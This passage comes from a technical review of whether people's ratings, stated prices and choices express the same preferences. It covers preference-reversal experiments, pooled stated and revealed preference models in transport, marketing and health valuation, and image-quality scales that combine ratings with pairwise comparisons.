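People who were noisier in one mode tended to be noisier in the others, but a person's attitude to risk in one mode did not predict their attitude to risk in another.

Probabilities are not necessarily a better measure than prices just because they agree more closely with choices. Each of the two main procedures included two questions with a known right answer, such as the value of a certain $12. Even when Collins and James ignored errors of one cent or one percentage point, 17% of participants got both questions wrong with prices and 30% did with probabilities. Blavatskyy's model does not allow any such errors. Collins and James suggest that people may make similar mistakes when they choose and when they state probabilities, so that choices and probabilities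 agree without either being right.

### Repeating both tasks

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, avoided most assumptions about the form of the noise by repeating every question. They also wanted to know whether choices are consistent with one another. Comparing both bets with a single sure amount, as Tversky and colleagues did, can mislead. Suppose people are indifferent between the two bets and somewhat prefer the sure amount to either. Because choices involving the long shot are noisier, they choose the long shot over the cash 27% of the time but the safe bet over the cash only 7% of the time. By chance alone, about 13% of people will choose the long shot over the cash, the cash over the safe bet and the safe bet over the long shot, while only about 3% will make the opposite cycle of choices.

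They therefore offered each bet against a range of sure amounts, four times each, with other questions in between. If someone always chose the bet when the sure amount was £7 or less and never when it was £8 or more, its value to that person was taken to be £7.50. Each person also chose directly between the two bets eight times. In the first experiment, with 101 people, the bets were a 70% chance of £15 and a 30% chance of £40. Only ten people's majority choice conflicted with the values inferred from their other choices. Nine of these conflicts were in the usual direction, and in those nine the inferred values differed by no more than £1.50.

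In the second experiment, 184 people chose repeatedly between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. They also stated a value for each bet four times. Loomes and Pogrebna made the valuation task as similar to a choice as they could. They did not mention prices, buying or selling. People moved a slider, which always started at zero, until they preferred the bet to the lower of two adjacent amounts but preferred the higher amount to the bet. The table counts the people whose majority choice conflicted with the values they stated.

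| Source of the values | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from repeated choices | 12 | 1 |
| Median of four stated values | 117 | 1 |

Of the 117 people, 102 chose the safe bet all eight times. Blavatskyy's model predicts that medians and majorities agree once there are enough answers. With only four values and eight choices, some conflicts could arise by chance, but chance cannot plausibly explain a ratio of 117 to 1.

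Careless answers do not explain it either. In Braga's example, a person who answered at random 40% of the time would choose the safe bet 80% of the time, and so would have only a 17% chance of choosing it eight times in a row. In this experiment, 69% of people chose it eight times in a row.

Preference noise also fails to explain why 85 people (46%) chose the safe bet every time but gave the long shot a median value above £12, the most that the safe bet could pay. Whenever a person values the long shot at more than £12, she must prefer it to the safe bet. If this happens half the time, she has a 1 in 256 chance of choosing the safe bet all eight times. If it happens less often, the median of her four stated values could still exceed £12 by chance. But however often it happens, at most about 3% of people should show this pattern if their preferences vary independently from question to question.

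The stated values were far from random. People who gave a high value to the long shot in one pair also tended to give a high value to the long shot from the first experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.92. For the two safe bets, the correlation was 0.85. But the correlation between stated values and the values inferred from the same person's choices was only 0.31 for the safe bet and 0.17 for the long shot.

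This counts against the idea that people set a price by running through imaginary choices. Blavatskyy's model shares that idea with decision field theory, a well-known psychological account. If people did set prices this way, those who valued a bet most in their choices should also have stated the highest values for it. The gap between a person's two stated values was unrelated to the gap between her two choice-based values (0.005), although it closely matched the gap between her stated values for the other pair (0.89). Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that the two tasks use different mental processes, each regular in its own way, but they have no model of the process behind the stated values.

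Their data do not support simple anchoring either. If each person started from the prize and took off a personal percentage that depended on the odds, people who overvalued the long shot should also have given high values to the safe bet, but the correlation between the two stated values was only 0.28. On average, people stated a value of £18.32 for the long shot, while their choices implied £6.55. The gap was much smaller for the safe bet, with a stated value of £8.87 and an implied value of £8.18. Loomes and Pogrebna use choices as the baseline for these comparisons but do not treat them as the true preferences.

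### Where the noise account holds and where it fails

The noise account works best when all the feedback is choices. Values inferred from choices conflicted with direct choices for only 7% to 10% of people, and by small amounts. Noise alone can also explain the number of reversals when people match probabilities to cash.

The noise-only account fails for values stated in money. Assuming that errors in valuing long shots mostly go upwards, so that even the median is too high, doesn't rescue it, because such an error is an offset that depends on the option, which amounts to a reweighting or process-change model. A monotone link can't reverse the order of the medians either.

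An experimenter needs several answers from the same person in each mode to separate noise from a mode effect. She can then compare that person's typical answers across modes instead of counting single reversals. As a useful control, she can infer values from repeated choices to check whether the conflict already exists among the choices. Changing the units of the answer is informative only if she also collects repeated answers, because noise and scale compatibility can produce the same shift.

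Decision times give some further evidence. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took longer over choices that ended in a reversal, and attributed this to noisy evaluations combined with overpricing. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) combined decision times with choice frequencies to separate real preferences from noise. They found that a substantial share of circular choices in two datasets reflected real preferences rather than noise around a consistent order. Their method covers only choices, so it cannot show what happens when the same people state prices.

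Repeating questions makes an experiment long. Loomes and Pogrebna judged that 200 to 300 questions were the most they could ask without losing people's attention, and Loomes has questioned the data from another study that asked for 1,600 choices in about 80 minutes. The repeats also have to be far enough apart that people do not remember their last answer, which would make them look less noisy than they are. A survey can avoid both problems by asking many people one question each, with a different sure amount for each group. That would estimate the typical value of a bet across the sample, but it could not show whether any one person's choices and prices disagree.

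## Travel, marketing and health surveys that pool two kinds of answers

A transport planner who wants to predict how many commuters would use a new light rail line cannot rely on past journeys, because nobody has ridden it yet. She can describe the line in a survey and ask people how they would travel, but their answers may differ from what they would do if they had to pay the fare. Researchers in transport and marketing therefore often combine actual choices, called revealed preferences, with survey choices, called stated preferences.

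Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, explain that actual purchases cover only existing products, whose attributes often vary together. For example, bigger cars tend to cost more. In a survey, the researcher can vary size and price separately, or offer a cheap electric car with a range of 500 miles. But people may weigh size and price differently in a survey than when they buy a car.

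### One set of weights and one relative scale

If V_i = Σ_k β_k x_ik is the weighted sum of option i's attributes, the usual pooled model gives these probabilities of choosing it:

P_actual(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j)

P_survey(i) = exp(λV_i) / Σ_j exp(λV_j)

The analyst looks for the weights β and the number λ that maximise the joint log-likelihood:

L(β, λ) = Σ_actual log P_actual + Σ_survey log P_survey.

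This is a noise-only model. The weights are the same in both kinds of data, and λ is the relative scale, or how closely survey choices track the reward compared with actual choices. If λ is 0.5, survey choices have twice the temperature of actual choices. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) credits Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990) and Swait and Louviere (1993) with explaining why this works. Researchers can estimate the ratio of the scales of two sets of choices, even though they cannot determine the scale of either set on its own.

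Suppose that actual choices alone give coefficients of −0.50 per dollar and −0.04 per minute of travel, while survey choices alone give −0.25 and −0.02. The survey coefficients are half as large, but people trade money for time at the same rate in both, 8 cents a minute, so a λ of 0.5 accounts for the whole difference.

Survey answers can be much noisier than behaviour. Hensher and colleagues describe a Dutch study by Morikawa that combined actual choices between rail and car with survey answers about how strongly people preferred one to the other. The two sets of coefficients were proportional, with a λ of 0.27. The errors in the survey answers therefore had a standard deviation about 3.7 times as large as those in the actual choices, and a variance about 14 times as large. (Hensher and colleagues put the variance at about four times, which is the ratio of the standard deviations.)

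Analysts usually add a constant for each option, such as bus or train, and let it differ between the two kinds of data. The constants stand for everything the attributes leave out, such as comfort. Hensher and colleagues exclude them from tests of whether preferences agree, because different things may be missing from each dataset. But because these offsets depend on the option, they can fit a reversed ranking, for instance when people mostly take the train but say in a survey that they would take the bus at the same fares and travel times. The pooled model therefore uses the same attribute weights for both datasets and lets the noise differ, but it also gives each dataset its own offsets for the options.

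### Testing the weights first and the noise second

Swait and Louviere's test asks first whether the two sets of weights are equal up to a scale factor, and only then whether the scales are equal. With K attributes, separate models have 2K weights, while the pooled model has K weights and λ. The statistic for the first step is

LR₁ = 2 [ (L_actual + L_survey) − L_pooled ],

where each L is the highest log-likelihood the model can reach. If the weights really are proportional, this follows a chi-square distribution with 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples. The second step compares the pooled model with a version in which λ is fixed at 1. The two differ by one parameter, so there is one degree of freedom:

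LR₂ = 2 [ L_pooled − L_pooled, λ=1 ].

This example uses invented numbers and four attributes: cost, riding time, walking time and waiting time. The counts exclude the constants for each option because all three models have the same number of them.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 8 | −2,093.3 |
| Common weights, free λ | 5 | −2,096.1 |
| Common weights, λ = 1 | 4 | −2,108.6 |

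In the first step, the statistic is 5.6 with three degrees of freedom, below the 7.81 needed to reject common weights at the 5% level, so the analyst keeps them. In the second step, it is 25.0 with one degree of freedom, far above the threshold of 3.84. She concludes that people weigh the attributes alike in both settings but answer with different amounts of noise.

If she had compared the separate models directly with the one in the last row, the statistic would have been 30.6 with four degrees of freedom, and she might have concluded that people's priorities change in a survey. Hensher and colleagues believe that many researchers have made this mistake. They cite a review of published studies in marketing, transport and environmental economics, according to which many reported differences in weights were most likely differences in noise.

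If the first step rejects common weights, the second has no clear meaning, because no single factor relates the two sets. Analysts then usually free the coefficients that disagree and keep the others common, as Helveston and colleagues describe. Suppose the pooled model in the example had reached only −2,101.3, for a statistic of 16.0. If giving walking time its own coefficient in each dataset raises the log-likelihood to −2,095.3, the statistic falls to 4.0. The model now has six parameters, which leaves two degrees of freedom. The statistic is below the corresponding threshold of 5.99, so the remaining weights can stay common. This is a reweighting model for walking time and a noise-only model for everything else. But if the analyst tries several coefficients and frees whichever helps most, the final test is too lenient. Partial pooling lets every coefficient differ a little, so the analyst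 doesn't have to make each one either fully common or fully separate.

### How often researchers reject common weights

Hensher and colleagues report more than a dozen tests of proportional weights, on data from different places, times and methods, with "few serious rejections". They do not list the tests or give an exact number. They think this record is strong enough that researchers in judgement and decision making should now have to show that noise cannot explain their findings.

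But most of the comparisons they name are between one set of choices and another. Commuters, freight shippers and moose hunters chose in real life and again in a survey, with different stakes but the same response mode. This agrees with Loomes and Pogrebna's later finding that people's choices between bets rarely conflict with the values inferred from their other choices, but it provides little evidence about prices or ratings.

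*Combining and Comparing Consumers' Stated Preference Ratings and Choice Responses* (Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest, 2000) reviewed earlier comparisons and found that preferences were mostly stable within one kind of question but less so across kinds, especially between choices and stated willingness to pay. Boxall and colleagues found that asking people what they would pay gave a value more than 20 times as high as a choice experiment did. They thought that people who named a price had probably ignored the alternatives open to them. Cameron and colleagues put different kinds of questions to seven separate samples. After allowing for different scales, they could not reject the hypothesis that choices and ratings reflected the same preferences, but the willingness-to-pay answers did not fit.

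Not every study finds that estimates from two kinds of choice data agree. *Reality Check*, by Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg, warns that estimates from choice experiments often differ markedly from those inferred from choices in the market.

A passed test can also be misleading. Helveston and colleagues simulated buyers whose true weights they knew. In real markets, stylish cars may cost more and still sell well, so a model that leaves out style will underestimate how much buyers dislike high prices. If people in a survey also care less about price because they aren't paying, both estimates are wrong in the same direction and the test shows no conflict. The test can also wrongly reject common weights when the actual choices come from only a few sets of products, as is typical of car sales.

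Another risk is that one dataset overwhelms the other. Surveys often contain more information about the weights, because their designers vary every attribute on purpose. Hensher and Louviere, in *A Comparison of Elasticities*, analysed commuting in six Australian cities. Dividing their time coefficients by their cost coefficients gives these values, in Australian dollars, for saving an hour on public transport:

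| | Survey choices | Actual choices | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding | 8.22 | 1.22 | 7.03 |
| Getting to and from the stop | 3.20 | 7.50 | 3.40 |

In the survey, commuters valued a shorter ride more than a shorter trip to the stop. Their actual choices suggest the opposite, but the riding-time estimate from those choices is imprecise, with a standard error about two-thirds the size of the coefficient. In the pooled model, Hensher and Louviere fixed the scale of actual choices at 1 and estimated scales between 0.40 and 0.56 for the survey options, where a lower scale means more noise. The pooled values are still close to the survey values, so a noisier source can determine most of the result.

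Pooling can improve predictions. In *Enriching Scanner Panel Models with Choice Experiments*, a model of laundry detergent purchases predicted held-out data significantly better when it also used data from a choice experiment.

### The same people rating and choosing yoghurt

Conlon and colleagues compared ratings and choices from the same people. Their 909 participants, regular yoghurt eaters in the Netherlands, imagined buying lunch in a cafeteria. Each participant rated eight yoghurts by stating the probability, from 0 to 100, of buying them. They then made eight choices, each between two yoghurts and the option of buying neither. The yoghurts differed in seven attributes, including price, fat content and artificial flavouring.

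The first model used one set of weights per person for both tasks and a link function for the ratings. Conlon and colleagues divided the ratings into eleven categories and estimated the cutpoints between them, so the link could have almost any increasing shape. The second model let the average and spread of the weights across people differ between the tasks. A likelihood-ratio test with 15 degrees of freedom rejected the first model in favour of the second, so a flexible monotone scale did not fully account for the differences between the tasks.

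The differences were modest, though. Price had about a 20% larger effect on ratings than on choices, and live cultures and recyclable packaging also mattered relatively more in the ratings. People who cared unusually strongly about an attribute when rating also tended to care unusually strongly about it when choosing. Conlon and colleagues estimated a parameter for this link at 0.94, where 1 means that a person's deviations from the average are the same in both tasks and 0 means that they are unrelated.

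They also tested the models on choices held back from the fitting. A model fitted to choices alone, the model with common weights and the model with separate weights predicted these about equally well, with common weights slightly better. With more than 14,000 answers, a test can detect differences too small to matter for predicting market shares. Those differences could matter more for estimating how much customers value a lower price.

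Conlon and colleagues found some support for the prominence effect, because the two most important attributes, fat content and artificial flavouring, counted for relatively more in choices. They found no support for scale compatibility, the idea that attributes stated as numbers get more weight in numerical ratings. They also considered that respondents might answer strategically, since someone who expects the manufacturer to set the price using her rating has a reason to exaggerate how much a high price puts her off. In that case, the larger price effect would be a distortion in the ratings rather than a change in what she wants.

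### Putting health on a scale from dead to full health

Health economists pool two kinds of answers to measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. They need a value for every state of health, with full health at 1 and being dead at 0.

One way to get such values is time trade-off. A person imagines living for ten years in some state of health and says how many years in full health would be equally good. If she answers seven years, the state has a value of 0.7. For a state she considers worse than being dead, both options include extra years in full health, so she still has time to give up. The lowest value she can give in the standard procedure is −1.

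In the other task, the person reads descriptions of two states and picks the better one. These paired choices are easier to answer, but unlike the time trade-off, they don't show how much better or worse either state is than being dead.

Researchers combine the tasks in a hybrid model. Let D be the total loss from a state's health problems, which is a sum of one coefficient for each problem. Then

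time trade-off value = 1 − D + ε

P(left over right) = σ(θ (D_right − D_left)).

The factor θ converts losses on the QALY scale to the scale of the choices, so it plays the same role as β_c in the noise-only model. θ was 7.41 in *EQ-5D-5L* (Olariu, Mohammed and colleagues, 2022), a study of 1,493 Romanians. At that value, people would choose a state that is 0.1 better on the QALY scale about 68% of the time, and one that is 0.3 better about 90% of the time.

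### The English values

*New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* (Feng, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) used a hybrid model to produce England's values for the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that describes health by five levels of problems on each of five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. This gives 20 coefficients, one for each level other than "no problems" on each dimension. Interviewers visited 996 people at home, and each person completed ten time trade-offs and seven paired choices. Feng and colleagues left out the time trade-offs of 84 people, most of whom had valued the worst possible state at least as highly as a very mild one.

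They estimated the coefficients from each task alone and from both together. In the table below, the coefficients from paired choices are divided by 5.29, so that the worst state has the same total loss in both tasks.

| Problem | Time trade-off | Paired choices, rescaled | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility: unable | 0.246 | 0.271 | 0.266 |
| Self-care: unable | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.207 |
| Usual activities: unable | 0.156 | 0.154 | 0.168 |
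| Pain: extreme | 0.301 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Anxiety: extreme | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.286 |
| Anxiety: severe | 0.313 | 0.253 | 0.282 |
| Mobility: moderate | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| Usual activities: moderate | 0.106 | 0.043 | 0.066 |

The two tasks give similar estimates for the worst level on each dimension, but their estimates differ more for some of the milder problems. Moderate problems with usual activities lower the estimated value of a health state about two and a half times as much in time trade-offs as in paired choices, a gap nearly three times its standard error. The order of this problem and moderate mobility problems is also reversed between the two tasks, although the difference between the two problems in time trade-offs is small enough to be chance.

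Pooling can help correct an obvious error. In the time trade-offs, severe anxiety came out worse than extreme anxiety, while paired choices put them in the right order. The hybrid model shrank the error but did not remove it, so Feng and colleagues added a rule that a more severe level of a problem can never lower the value of a health state by less than a milder level does. The right order is known in advance here, but there is no comparable way to tell whether moderate problems with usual activities should lower the value by 0.106 or 0.043.

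Feng and colleagues assumed that the same preferences lay behind both tasks, though they noted that the tasks gave different estimates. Their published fit statistics allow a rough version of Swait and Louviere's first step. They used the deviance information criterion (DIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The separate models have a combined DIC of 64,353.8, and the hybrid without the ordering rule has 64,359.4. The separate models have 18 more parameters, because the hybrid replaces one set of 20 coefficients with a slope and a constant. The DIC adds about two points per parameter, so the likelihood-ratio statistic would be about 42 (36 + 5.6). This is above 28.9, the threshold for rejecting common weights with 18 degrees of freedom. However, these models treat all the answers from one person as independent, which exaggerates the evidence.

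The constant in Feng and colleagues' hybrid model does slightly more than allow for different noise in the two tasks. It adds the same amount to every coefficient in the paired choices, so a health state with problems on four dimensions gets four times the addition of a state with a problem on one. The model can therefore give the number of affected dimensions a different weight in each task.

### What a close match between coefficients can hide

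Many national studies check for proportional weights by eye. Olariu and colleagues plotted the Romanian estimates from the two tasks against each other and judged them close enough to a straight line to use a hybrid model. The two models' predicted values had a correlation above 0.9. Omelyanovskiy, Musina and colleagues (2021), in *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Russia*, interviewed 300 people about a three-level version of the questionnaire and also took a roughly linear plot as support for pooling.

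The 20 English coefficients from the two tasks have a correlation of 0.95, even though the tasks disagree about usual activities. This correlation is weak evidence of agreement, because any sensible set of coefficients would treat severe problems as much worse than slight ones. In the Romanian study, paired choices alone put slight and moderate self-care problems in the wrong order. The hybrid model corrected the order, but the error returned when Olariu and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the population.

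The hybrid estimates also look more certain. For moderate problems with usual activities, the standard error is 0.018 in the time trade-offs, about 0.012 in the rescaled paired choices and 0.009 in the hybrid. The added precision is real only if both tasks measure the same loss. Otherwise, 0.066 is a precise estimate of a compromise between two different losses, and it depends on how many questions of each kind the researchers asked.

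For the worst state of health, pooling changes the value less than other modelling decisions do. The value is −0.20 from the time trade-offs alone and about −0.23 from the hybrid. Feng and colleagues' preferred model, which also divides people into three groups by how much health problems reduce their values, puts it at −0.285. That figure is so low partly because the model treats some answers as limits. For example, a value of −1 may mean −1 or anything lower, and repeated zeros may hide values below zero. The same model would have given −0.110 if the researchers had taken every answer at face value. They admit that their treatment of the zeros was "rather arbitrary". A critic could therefore reject the English values for the worst states without objecting to pooling.

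For milder problems, the choice of task can matter more. A treatment that removes moderate problems with usual activities for ten years gains 1.06 QALYs at the time trade-off weight, 0.43 at the rescaled paired-choice weight and 0.66 at the hybrid weight. Feng and colleagues suggest that time trade-off is closest to the decisions health services face, because it makes people weigh length of life against quality of life. This is a reason to trust time trade-off over paired choices that doesn't depend on how well either model fits.

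## Quality-scoring studies that combine ratings with comparisons

Engineers who compress images and video need to know how bad the damage looks to viewers. In some experiments people rate one image at a time, and in others they compare two. The scores are then used to train programs that judge quality automatically. Raw scores from different experiments are not directly comparable. The same image might get 4 out of 5 in one experiment and 2 in another, because the participants trained on different examples or saw a different range of damage.

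In *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) proposed a link model that puts ratings and comparisons on one scale. They had both for the same images, so they could plot one set of scores against the other and see the shape of the relationship.

### A unit of agreement

Comparisons follow the usual choice rule, but with normal errors instead of Gumbel ones. If q_i is the true quality of image i and each error has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of √2·σ, so

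P(i over j) = Φ((q_i − q_j) / (√2·σ)).

Comparisons don't determine the unit of q, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fix it by setting σ to 1.048. With this value, 75% of people pick the better image when the gap in q is 1, 91% when it is 2, and just under 98% when it is 3. They call the unit a just-objectionable difference because people judge how far each image falls short of a perfect original, rather than whether two images look different. A blurred copy and a noisy copy of a photograph look different, but the gap between them is zero if people find them equally bad.

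If viewer k gives image i the mark m_ik, the model for ratings is

a·m_ik + b = q_i + ε_ik, where ε_ik ~ N(0, c²σ²).

Here a is the slope and b the offset, and they convert ratings into quality rather than quality into ratings. The third parameter, c, is the noise of a rating relative to the noise in a comparison. When c is 1.5, the error in a converted rating has a standard deviation one and a half times as large as σ. (The formula printed in the paper also multiplies this spread by a, so c has this meaning only if the analyst first rescales the ratings to bring a close to 1.)

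The parameter c mixes real inconsistency with stable differences in how people use the rating form, so it can be high even when people rate carefully. For example, someone who gives every image a low mark adds to the spread of the ratings, but her severity cancels out when she compares two images.

### Whether the link is a straight line

The first check used 60 compressed videos with a high dynamic range (a wide span from dark to bright). The ratings correlated at 0.98 with the scores from comparisons alone, and a straight line fitted the relationship well.

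The second used TID2013, a collection of about 3,000 distorted versions of 25 images, which originally included only comparisons. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had 22 people rate 175 of the images from 0 to 100 and dropped one person as an outlier. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.90. A line again fitted well, except for a few of the worst images, which did even worse in the comparisons than their ratings implied. A rating scale that can't go below 0 would produce this pattern, but the researchers thought there was too little evidence to justify fitting a curve.

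In *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) also tried curves on TID2013 and on LIVE, a collection of 779 rated images. The table gives the share of variance that each shape explains, adjusted for the number of parameters.

| | Straight line | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TID2013 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| LIVE | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

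The cubic curve for LIVE also changed direction over part of its range, which would have given better images worse ratings, so the study kept the straight line.

The curves still leave 21% of the variance unexplained in TID2013 and 11% in LIVE, so most of the remaining disagreement probably isn't due to the shape of the link. Much of it may be sampling error. But if people penalised noise more heavily when rating and blur more heavily when comparing, noisy images would fall on one side of the curve and blurred images on the other. That pattern and random scatter can produce the same overall measure of fit.

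The model also assumes that every comparison is equally noisy, although comparing a damaged image of a beach with a damaged portrait seems harder than comparing two damaged copies of the same beach image. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested this assumption with ten participants and ten groups of six images. People took slightly longer over the harder comparisons (3.9 seconds versus 3.3), but neither the time nor the noise differed significantly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

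### How noisy each mode is, and what pooling gained

Ratings were noisier than comparisons for the videos (c = 1.5) and for TID2013 (c = 1.24), but less noisy for LIVE (c = 0.8). Since c depends on the experiment, an analyst can't use a value from another study. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend running a small pilot with both ratings and comparisons, then continuing with comparisons if c is above 1 and ratings if it is below.

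They also reanalysed four sets of human judgements that Shah and colleagues had collected on questions with known answers. The table shows root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Task | c | Ratings only | Comparisons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.91 | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Ages of people in photos | 0.76 | 0.442 | – | 0.388 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 1.74 | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 |
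| Number of spelling mistakes | 0.81 | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 |

Pooling gave the best estimates for distances and ages. Ages had no score from comparisons alone, because no comparisons linked some groups of photos to others. For piano notes and spelling mistakes, the pooled estimate was less accurate than the better mode alone, even though it used more answers. If the model were exactly right, c would give the noisier answers less influence, and extra data should help on average. Two losses in four tasks could be bad luck, or they could mean that people share some errors, such as overlooking the same misspelling, while the model treats errors as independent.

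For both the videos and the TID2013 images, the scores pooled from ratings and comparisons had a correlation above 0.99 with the scores from comparisons alone. The ratings therefore had little influence on the pooled scores, but this doesn't show that they agreed with the comparisons. Comparisons were also quicker to collect, at 3.4 seconds per pair in TID2013 against 7.7 seconds per rating.

Ratings are more useful for connecting images that nobody has compared. In a simulation with ten observers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues split the comparisons into two unconnected groups and deleted a fifth of the ratings. Combining the remaining ratings with these comparisons gave an error of 0.207, compared with 0.200 for fully connected comparisons that took about the same time.

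*LEHA-CVQAD* (Gushchin, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) relies on this for 6,240 compressed video clips made from 59 originals. More than 15,000 people gave about 1.8 million answers, but they compared only versions of the same original. To connect the originals, about 1,500 other people rated the best, middle and worst versions of each, and the original itself, from 0 to 20. The study replaced the normal choice rule with the logistic one and kept the 75% unit. It reused the 2019 paper's straight line without retesting it. Because the ratings are used to align one original with another, all the versions of an original could be shifted up or down together if the true link is curved.

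### Merging four collections

Mikhailiuk and colleagues then merged TID2013 and LIVE with two smaller collections of high-dynamic-range images, giving 4,159 images in total. They gave each source its own a, b and c, and set the quality of every undamaged original to 0. Twenty people made 6,000 new comparisons, both within and between collections. Together, the new and existing data contained 571,215 comparisons and 27,676 ratings.

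The separate slopes and offsets would have been of little use without the new comparisons. As an alternative, Mikhailiuk and colleagues trained a neural network without any comparisons between collections. The network gave each image a common score, and a separate slope and offset for each collection converted that score to the collection's original marks. These common scores had an average correlation of only 0.27 with people's choices between images from different collections.

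The merged scale did much better on choices held back from the fitting. It correctly ordered 97% of pairs from different collections when the images were at least one unit apart, and 90% when they were more than 0.75 apart. For the two high-dynamic-range collections, which originally had only ratings, differences on the merged scale had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with held-out choices, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method that aligned the same ratings using automatic quality measures. Unlike the simulations, these results are evidence that a scale built partly from ratings can predict which image people will pick. But the 97% figure excludes pairs less than one unit apart, whose order would be most likely to be reversed by a small difference between ratings and choices.

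The choice of collections also made agreement more likely. Before merging, Mikhailiuk and colleagues ran pilot comparisons and left out any collection whose published scores had little or no relation to the new answers. One rejected collection had a rank correlation of 0.27. They note that people in their experiment could flip between a damaged image and its original, which made them especially sensitive to blocky compression marks in smooth areas of sky.

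If that explains the conflict, the procedure changed how much one kind of damage counted, as in a reweighting model. The cause would be how people viewed the images, not whether they rated or compared them, but anyone who pooled the answers would face the same problem. Rejecting the collection makes sense when the aim is clean training data, but it means that the agreement among the remaining four cannot show how often ratings and comparisons agree in general.

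### Ratings as comparisons with a threshold

Two models from 2026 treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. In SCoRa, the model that Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, propose, that item has a score θ_0, which the model learns along with the scores of the real items. The probability of giving item i the rating t is

P(t) ∝ g(t)·exp(t(θ_i − θ_0)).

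The function g describes the ratings of an item exactly at the threshold, and the exponential shifts them upwards as the item improves. Comparisons follow the same rule, with their own function f in place of g and the gap between two real items in place of θ_i − θ_0. If a comparison has only two possible answers, −1 and +1, this is the logistic choice rule. If g is a normal curve with variance s², completing the square gives

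t ~ N(s²(θ_i − θ_0), s²),

which is a straight-line link with normal noise, much like the 2019 model. The expected rating rises with θ_i for every g that allows more than one answer. SCoRa is therefore a link model, and no choice of f and g lets it explain a majority reversal.

Fageot and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The first is that raising an item's rating never lowers its estimated score relative to the threshold, and answering a comparison more strongly in favour of an item never shrinks its estimated lead over the other item. An additional rating, however, raises the item relative to the threshold only if it is higher than the model predicted. The second guarantee is that adding, removing or changing one answer can move the estimated scores by no more than a fixed amount, which limits the influence of bad data. That amount grows with the largest answer allowed, so the guarantee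 offers no protection when ratings have no upper limit, as under a normal distribution.

These guarantees are about how the estimate is calculated, so they hold even when a rating overweights style. Such a rating still moves the item's score in the direction of the rating, whether or not the person would choose that item.

Fageot and colleagues tested the method under a wrong model by generating answers with flat functions f and g and fitting them with normal curves. The method recovered 100 true scores almost as well, and the correlation approached 1 as the number of answers grew. But the model was wrong only about the shape of the noise, and a program still generated every rating and comparison from the same scores. The test, like Baur and colleagues' simulations, therefore cannot show whether people's answers come from a single scale.

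In the same simulations, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mix of ratings and comparisons when each used the same amount of the budget and the program picked pairs at random. Mixing helped when mistakes about the best items counted far more than others, a few items were much better than the rest, a comparison used as much of the budget as three or eight ratings, and early ratings decided which items to compare. In the most favourable case, which also gave the model a known grouping of the items, a score-weighted correlation rose from about 0.6 with either mode alone to more than 0.9 with both. The exact mix hardly mattered, as long as each mode got at least a tenth of the budget.

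The other model is Goldberger and Rudi's. A planner can set its threshold and its two precisions from ordinary quantities: how often a comparison picks the better of two random items, how often a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is correct, and what share of items get a thumbs-up. In their main simulations, comparisons are right 85% of the time and ratings 75%, and the budget equals the cost of four ratings per item. Selecting the best items with ratings alone lost between 1.3 and 16 times as much quality as selecting them with both ratings and comparisons. When a comparison cost as much as two ratings, comparisons alone did about as well as both together. Raising a comparison's cost to that of three ratings increased the loss by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone, and by 43% to 88% with both.

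The method was also tested with wrong accuracies and thresholds, and with evaluators who differed from one another. In 16 of 18 cases the loss changed by between −9% and +27%. In the other two it rose by 41% and 74% because the evaluators were more accurate than assumed. The method's estimates for items with several thumbs-up became overconfident, and it started comparing those items before it had rated enough of the others. None of the 18 cases had raters who preferred one item and choosers who preferred another.

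### Why one scale is enough for damaged images

Mikhailiuk and colleagues distinguish impairment, which is how far an image falls short of its original, from aesthetics, which includes lighting and composition. Their participants judged impairment and could look at the original, so they all had the same standard for a perfect image.

Judging impairment also involves few trade-offs. Many comparisons are between a mildly and a heavily compressed copy of the same picture, where the mild one is better in every respect, so it wins under any weights. When two copies have different kinds of damage, one is usually much more damaged than the other. Suppose one copy has 5 units of blur and another has 1 unit of noise. The noisy copy wins unless a unit of noise bothers people more than five times as much as a unit of blur. A modest shift of weights between rating and comparing would reverse the order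 only of copies with nearly equal damage, and these reversals barely affect a correlation across images that range over ten units of quality.

Scale compatibility has nothing to work on here either, because nobody rates a photograph in units of blur.

These conditions do not hold for everything that people rate and compare. Goldberger and Rudi cite the 2019 image study as evidence that one latent utility can fit both human ratings and comparisons, and they propose their method for choosing job applicants, award nominees and language models. But a job applicant has no undamaged original, and in Tversky and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of two candidates for an engineering job reversed between choosing and matching.

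## How far ratings and choices of AI outputs disagree

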